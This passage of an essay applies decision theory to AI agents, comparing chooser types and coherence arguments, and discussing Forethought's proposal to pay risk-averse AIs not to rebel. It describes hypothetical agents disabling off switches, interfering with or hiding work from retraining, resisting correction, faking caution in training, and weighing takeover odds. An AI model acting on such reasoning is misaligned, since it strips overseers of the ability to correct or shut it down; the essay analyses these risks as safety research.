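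Agents can also abandon a plan because their goal has changed. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studied this in a simulation where agents managed a stock portfolio. Some had to return to an assigned goal, such as minimizing emissions, after a period of pursuing another, such as profit. At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal and classified each answer as the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture. An agent whose goal has drifted may break its plan under any of the norms.

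*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tested whether telling an agent to commit to a strategy affects its behavior, using filler text of the same length as a control. The commitment prompt made the agent's behavior vary less between runs, but the researchers found no evidence that it made the answers more accurate. The prompt also differed from the filler in wording and tone, so the effect may not come from commitment itself.

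*Empty Commitments* (2026) cites studies in which agents accepted instructions and then violated them, and in which models broke public promises for gain. These studies show that a model's word is unreliable, but they don't establish that models abandon their plans, because a model that breaks a promise may have planned to do so from the start.

It can also be hard to tell when a model has settled on an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyzed 1,004 decisions and found that the action the model favored changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. An early sentence that sounds like a plan may therefore express only one of several passing preferences.

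### A test that would separate the norms

The lock-in example could provide a direct test, but only for a model that values gambles in the right way, so researchers would first have to measure the model's valuation. They could ask what sure sum the model considers as good as B, a half chance of $3 million, and then what prize, at a 2/3 chance, it considers as good as a 1/3 chance of $3 million. An expected utility maximizer gives the same amount both times, while the lock-in agent gives $750,000 and then about $1.07 million.

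Asking an agent for amounts is safer than comparing two of its choices. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that paired choices are biased against expected utility when an agent chooses partly at random. Suppose an expected utility maximizer prefers A to B but makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, and it picks A 90% of the time when A and B stand alone. Under a standard model of random choice, it picks the plan for A only about 81% of the time in the lock-in tree, where the difference in expected utility is a third smaller. It will then switch from A to B in about 17% of pairs of choices and from B to A in about 8%, which looks like a systematic violation of Independence.

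If no model has a suitable valuation, researchers could try to install one. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to match preset levels of risk aversion, but all their targets satisfied expected utility. A simpler approach is to put the lock-in agent's formula in the prompt. The formula doesn't specify whether to apply it to the remaining options or to the whole tree, so the model would still have to choose. The result might reflect how the model interprets instructions more than any norm of its own.

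The researchers would next vary the situations the model faces and what it knows. They can do this more cleanly than with people because they can start a new session and control exactly what the model sees. In the table, every agent except the expected utility maximizer has the lock-in valuation, and the lock is available only in the last row.

| What the model meets | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute | History-dependent | Expected utility maximizer |
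|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alone | A | A | A | A | Whichever it prefers |
| No plan, but told of the 1/3 risk it ran | A | A | A | B | The same option |
| Its own plan, with the risk left out | A | A | B | A | The same option |
| Its own plan, and told of the risk | A | A | B | B | The same option |
| Offered the lock for $10,000 at the start, then the whole tree | Declines, takes A | Pays, gets B | Declines, takes B | Declines, takes B | Declines, takes the same option |

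The second and third rows separate the resolute chooser, which needs a plan, from the history-dependent one, which needs to know what risk it ran. The lock separates the naive chooser from the sophisticated one. Researchers could also separate these two by asking them at the start what they expect to choose. The naive chooser would say B, and the sophisticated chooser would say A. An updateless agent with the lock-in valuation would match the history-dependent chooser throughout, so researchers would need a further test with a predictor to tell them apart.

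The experiment would need several controls. A model might take B in the third row only because it tends to repeat what is in its prompt, so some runs should include a plan that someone else wrote, and others filler of the same length. The model's own plan must not mention the risk, or a history-dependent chooser could work out what happened. In the second row, the model might take the mention of a risk as a hint to gamble. Researchers can check this by reducing the risk to 10%, since a history-dependent chooser would then take A. They should also swap the order of the options, because models have position biases, and disguise the story, because a model that recognized the prisoner's dilemma in a haiku contest will probably recognize the Allais paradox. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error of each percentage would be at most 5 points.

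Existing studies fill only the first row of the table, and only partly. Tak and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, measured how models choose between gambles offered on their own, though not with these amounts. The marshmallow task and the commitment prompt suggest ways to test the rows with plans, but neither includes a gamble whose appeal changes after a chance event. The Kimi K2.6 study fills none of the cells. Running the whole table on that model before and after its training could show whether learning to treat a copy's choice as fixed also makes a model ignore the risks it has already run.

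## What each kind of chooser implies for arguments about AI risk

Even if training produced agents that maximize expected utility, it would take more to show that they were dangerous. The risk argument joins three claims:

- *Coherence:* advanced AI agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility.
- *Goal-directedness:* agents that behave this way pursue goals in the world.
- *Power-seeking:* agents that pursue goals in the world gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change them.

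Arguments about exploitation bear directly only on coherence. The other two claims need separate support, because an agent could satisfy every axiom without pursuing any goal we would recognize. An agent could also violate Independence and still want as much money and computing power as it can get.

### Utility over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that an agent can be coherent without pursuing goals. Suppose we know what an agent would do after every possible history of the universe. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 at each step if the agent does what it would in fact do after that history, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes this function perfectly, whatever it does. This works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with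 "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit either.

Shah also points out that most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern probabilities. In a world where the agent could predict everything with certainty, the axioms would require little more than transitive preferences. Yet a capable agent with bad goals would be just as dangerous in that world, so the danger can't come from the axioms. Omohundro's 2008 paper instead bases its conclusions about self-protection and resources on its definition of an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them.

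The obvious response is to restrict what the utility function can depend on, which Richard Ngo examined in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveler who pays $50 for each leg of a circular trip between three cities may simply like circular trips if utility depends on whole histories, but the trip looks wasteful if utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment. This restriction also excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because the state of the world at any single moment may not show whether the writer succeeded. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. To call the trip wasteful, we have to decide which differences between states matter, and coherence theorems don't provide a way to do that.

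Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gave the main reply. Shah showed that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, but it could still make some behavior much more likely. And an agent whose behavior can be explained as coherent isn't necessarily coherent, since coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behavior.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had for $5. If the assistant cares about the user's money and fitness but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such an agent to settle on a consistent exchange rate between the things it already wanted, which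 makes it waste less and pursue its goals more effectively. Although an observer could suppose that the assistant likes this exact sequence of purchases, it is unlikely to end up wanting a particular sequence for its own sake.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah showed that coherence has no effect on behavior, but it assumes that the agent already wanted something. The AI Impacts page therefore predicts pressure toward goal-directedness only for agents that are already somewhat goal-directed. Grace leaves open how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still violate expected utility in the Allais paradox.

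Reducing waste doesn't require maximizing expected utility either. The sophisticated chooser in the lock-in example would waste less if it became resolute, but it would still violate Independence.

### Agents that people might want to build

Shah agreed that nobody would build his twitching robot. A version of the objection from May 2026 concerns useful agents. A trading program could get a utility of 1 for making the trade that a pure profit maximizer would make if that trade is legal, and for making no trade if it isn't. This program would maximize a utility function and earn as much as the profit maximizer wherever the law allows, but it would have no reason to break the law for profit. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without trying to hack its opponent's computer.

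On this view, decision theory can't show that useful, powerful AI would be dangerous. The danger depends on which agents are easy to train, which ones people choose to deploy, and which constraints remain once AI systems do most AI research. Developers often have reason to prefer a constrained agent, since they may not trust an agent's calculations even if they trust its values. One crude way to get a constrained agent is to train a maximizer, then train a second agent to imitate it except where the maximizer breaks a rule. That might double the cost of training, and it wouldn't help if the maximizer were already too dangerous to train.

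The best reply is that training should remove strange preferences over histories, just as it removes circular preferences that reduce reward. When an environment rewards later outcomes, an agent that runs in circles or cares only about making certain movements will usually earn less reward than one that aims for those outcomes. We can therefore infer little about which agents training will produce from the fact that utility functions can represent such strange preferences.

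I find this convincing about the twitching robot, but less so about the trading program. The program's legal constraint lowers its reward only if training rewards illegal profits. That could easily happen, because a market prices a trade within a day, while a court may take years to decide whether the trade was legal. To prevent this, developers would have to reward acceptable conduct as well as results, and they might not be able to recognize acceptable conduct.

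On this reply, the agent's goals come from what developers reward, so the coherence theorems no longer support the conclusion that it has goals. Bales similarly suggests that working out what goals an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than modeling how it decides.

### What an expected utility maximizer has to value

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task, partly because people may shut it down first. Disabling its off switch would raise the chance to 98%. An updating maximizer that gets a utility of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise will disable the switch. Another maximizer gets 1 only if it finishes the task and leaves the switch alone. Disabling the switch would reduce its expected utility from 0.90 to 0, so it won't.

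Both agents satisfy every axiom and update on what they observe. The risk argument fits only the agent that cares about the result and not how it's achieved. To predict large-scale power-seeking, we also need to assume that the agent cares about results over a long period and keeps finding uses for more resources.

### Guarding against later choices

Most agents with goals have some reason to protect them. Ngo explains this with two extreme cases. If an agent has no power to achieve its goals, changing them makes no difference. If it can achieve them perfectly, no change could make things better by its current standards, and many changes would make them worse. So the more capable an agent is, the more it stands to lose from a change in its goals.

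A sophisticated chooser with the lock-in valuation will pay to stop its later self from choosing A, even if nobody changes its preferences. It would also pay someone to alter its later preferences so that it took B. It therefore aims to control its later choices, and it might welcome one change to its preferences while resisting another.

Its precautions could be a problem for the people overseeing it. If the agent locks in B, people who later want it to take A may not be able to switch it back. In a longer task, it might hand the remaining work to a program that it can't stop, or make an irreversible decision early. Either step would prevent it from changing course later, and could prevent its developers from correcting it.

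The norms also differ for expected utility maximizers when developers plan to retrain them, because their usual agreement depends on stable preferences. A naive chooser starts its plan without considering whether the retrained agent will finish it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what the retrained agent will do, and may hurry, hide its work or interfere with the retraining. A resolute chooser intends to carry out its plan, but retraining may remove its resolve. If it foresees this, it has the same reason to interfere as the sophisticated chooser.

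The naive chooser is the easiest to retrain, but its promises are less reliable. When asked whether it will hand over control at the end of a task, it reports its current plan. It could answer sincerely and still refuse when the time comes.

### Agreements, threats and old plans

Resolute agents may be easier to make agreements with. Suppose developers offer an AI $1,000 now if it will later write an honest report on its own flaws, which would cost it the equivalent of $100. An agent that cares only about money and considers only what it can still get has no reason to write the report once it has the money, unless refusing would cost it future payments. Developers who foresee this won't make the offer. A resolute agent that plans to write the report can accept the money, write the report and end up $900 ahead.

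A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start. If the developers can't tell what it plans, its best plan is to take the $1,000 and write nothing. Resoluteness makes agreements possible only if the offer depends on what the agent will do, for example because the developers can inspect its plans or have seen how it behaved in similar cases. Resoluteness could also make the agent's threats credible. An updating agent might back down once carrying out a threat would only hurt it, while a resolute agent could follow through because threatening had been part of its best plan.

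People may also want to change a plan after a resolute agent has adopted it. A request to stop is new information, and McClennen's agent can reconsider when it learns something relevant that its plan didn't cover. Stopping the agent is harder if it foresaw the request and planned to refuse, perhaps because a reputation for refusing would discourage people from asking. But if the agent originally planned to accept correction, its resolve would help it do so even after it had come to prefer something else. So overseers would need to know both what the agent had planned and how firmly it kept its plans.

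### Why isolated tests can mislead

Developers often test an agent by giving it one choice and seeing what it does. If the agent is an updating expected utility maximizer with stable preferences, the result is good evidence of how it would make the same choice inside a longer task, as long as its beliefs and the possible outcomes are the same. The result is weaker evidence about resolute and history-dependent choosers. Ngo makes the related point that when an agent's utility depends on whole histories, its later actions can depend on the past in any way.

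Suppose developers test how large a prize must be before an agent with the lock-in valuation will give up a sure sum for a 50% chance of the prize. In an isolated test, the prize must be more than four times the sure sum. Now suppose the agent faces the same choice 20 steps into a task, where each step had a 2% chance of failing and leaving it with nothing, so it had about a 2/3 chance of getting this far. If it is history-dependent, it now gambles when the prize is more than 2.8 times the sure sum. After a long series of risks, a prize barely more than twice the sure sum would be enough.

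A resolute agent would do the same if it had planned for the choice from the start. The test therefore makes both agents look more cautious than they would be in the task. If the sure sum stands for cooperating with people and the gamble for trying to seize power, developers could approve an agent that would try to seize power during deployment. To catch this, they would need to test the agent within whole tasks and vary the risks it had already run.

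### Preferential gaps and shutdown

Preferential gaps weaken the prediction that advanced AI will resist shutdown, but only if the gaps are between the right options. Kay's inability to compare painting with the beach wouldn't affect how she felt about someone ending her vacation early. Thornley's proposal, which DReST training is meant to implement, puts the gap between shutting down early and shutting down late. An agent with that gap has no reason to give up anything for more time. An agent that was merely indifferent between the two would resist shutdown if doing so earned it one extra dollar.

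But the gap permits the agent to delay its shutdown when it can do so without giving anything up, because it has no preference against that either. The theory only rules out giving something up to delay shutdown. That still prevents resistance in many realistic cases, since resisting people usually takes effort or puts the agent's other aims at risk. The agent may still do harm before it shuts down, because it still pursues its other aims, as Thornley and colleagues' maze agents did when they went after the best coins.

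### Resources without expected utility

The maze agents show why giving up expected utility doesn't remove the incentive to gain resources. The lock-in agent has this incentive too. Whether it is naive, sophisticated, resolute or history-dependent, it will take extra money that comes without risk or conditions.

Kay's case is similar. More money would buy her a better painting course or a longer stay at the beach, so she can prefer having it without deciding how to spend it. An agent that cares about outcomes will usually want resources if they can help it bring about outcomes it likes better, whether or not its preferences are complete or satisfy Independence.

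The exceptions are agents that care only about their own conduct, or that already have enough for what they want. So an agent's attitude to power depends mostly on what it values. But how it values gambles determines how much risk it will take to gain power and what people would have to offer it not to try.

### Paying risk-averse AIs to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organization Forethought accepts that it may be very hard to train AIs not to want resources. It proposes training them to care less and less about each additional dollar. If such an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, people could pay it not to rebel.

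Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips and would have a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebelled. It has little reason not to try, since people would shut it down if it openly pursued its goal. People could offer to pay it for cooperating and let it spend the money on paperclips. But if it values resources in proportion to their amount, even a guaranteed payment would have to be worth more than half the universe to persuade it not to rebel.

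Forethought wants AIs to have *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means that the AI values a total wealth of *w* dollars at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*)

Here α determines how cautious the AI is. With Forethought's example value of 0.01, the AI's first $69 gives it a utility of 0.5, and no amount of money can raise its utility above 1. Suppose the AI would get nothing if a rebellion failed, and it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebelling then has an expected utility of at most 0.5, while cooperating for $394 has slightly more than 0.5, so the AI cooperates.

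The table compares this AI with two others. The amounts are roughly what would make cooperation as good as a 50% chance of taking over.

| How the AI values resources | If it is sure of payment | If it sees a 51% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their amount | 50% of the universe | 98% of the universe |
| Lock-in valuation | 25% of the universe | 97% of the universe |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 | $69 | $394 |

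The lock-in agent's caution hardly makes deals easier once payment is uncertain, because the agent also dislikes the risk of not being paid. Deals with Forethought's AI are cheap because its utility has an upper limit, so even the whole universe would give it only twice as much utility as $69.

If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying tens to thousands of times more than the minimum, both as a margin for error and because AIs may deserve it.

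Training doesn't have to produce an exact value of α. An AI ten thousand times less cautious would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be worth paying for very capable work. Too much caution is also a problem, because with α at 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

An agent with this kind of risk aversion satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives this as a reason to prefer this kind of risk aversion to theories like Buchak's, which allow violations of Independence. Another advantage is that the AI's choices don't change as it gets richer or when it faces unrelated risks. If it would refuse each of several independent gambles, it would also refuse all of them together. By contrast, a resolute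 chooser with the lock-in valuation becomes bolder when it faces several gambles in a row.

So an updating expected utility maximizer with the right utility function might be the safest kind of chooser for this proposal. Training on average reward can also favor that utility function. Forethought suggests paying AIs during training according to the reward they earn, with payments that rise increasingly fast as the reward increases. For example, a reward of 0.5 could pay $69 and a reward of 0.9 could pay $230. An AI that maximized its average payment would prefer an even chance of a 0.9 reward or nothing, which pays $115 on average, to a certain reward of 0.5. Its average reward would then be only 0.45, so training would count against that choice.

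The proposal depends on the AI keeping its attitude to risk when the stakes are far higher than in training. Developers could train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes up to $100,000, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in initial experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. An AI that already wanted vast resources might also fake caution throughout training.

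Satisfying the axioms removes one reason for the AI to abandon its caution, but there could be others. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and every dollar buys the same number. Its goal conflicts with its caution about money. Forethought conjectures that training would resolve this conflict by changing what the AI ultimately wants, because an AI that reasoned badly or misunderstood money would do poorly at other tasks. But Grace's argument suggests that an agent may resolve conflicting preferences in more than one way, and this AI might keep its goal and drop its caution.

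The deals also have to be credible. Developers control most of what an AI sees, and people often make AIs offers they don't intend to keep. Forethought recommends building a record of real payments, making public commitments, and setting up institutions such as a charitable trust that must honor reasonable requests. Small payments help, since an AI can more easily believe that people will hand over $394 than half the universe. People could promise to pay later for work they can't yet evaluate, such as alignment research. At the same discount rate, a payment due in five years would have to be about $633 instead of $394.

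*Risk-Averse AIs* also warns against giving such an AI the sole aim of maximizing human welfare. The AI might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse.

Payment stops working when an AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Extremely powerful AIs could think this, however cautious they are. Forethought therefore hopes to make deals with less powerful AIs first, paying them to reveal any bad goals they have and to help align their successors.
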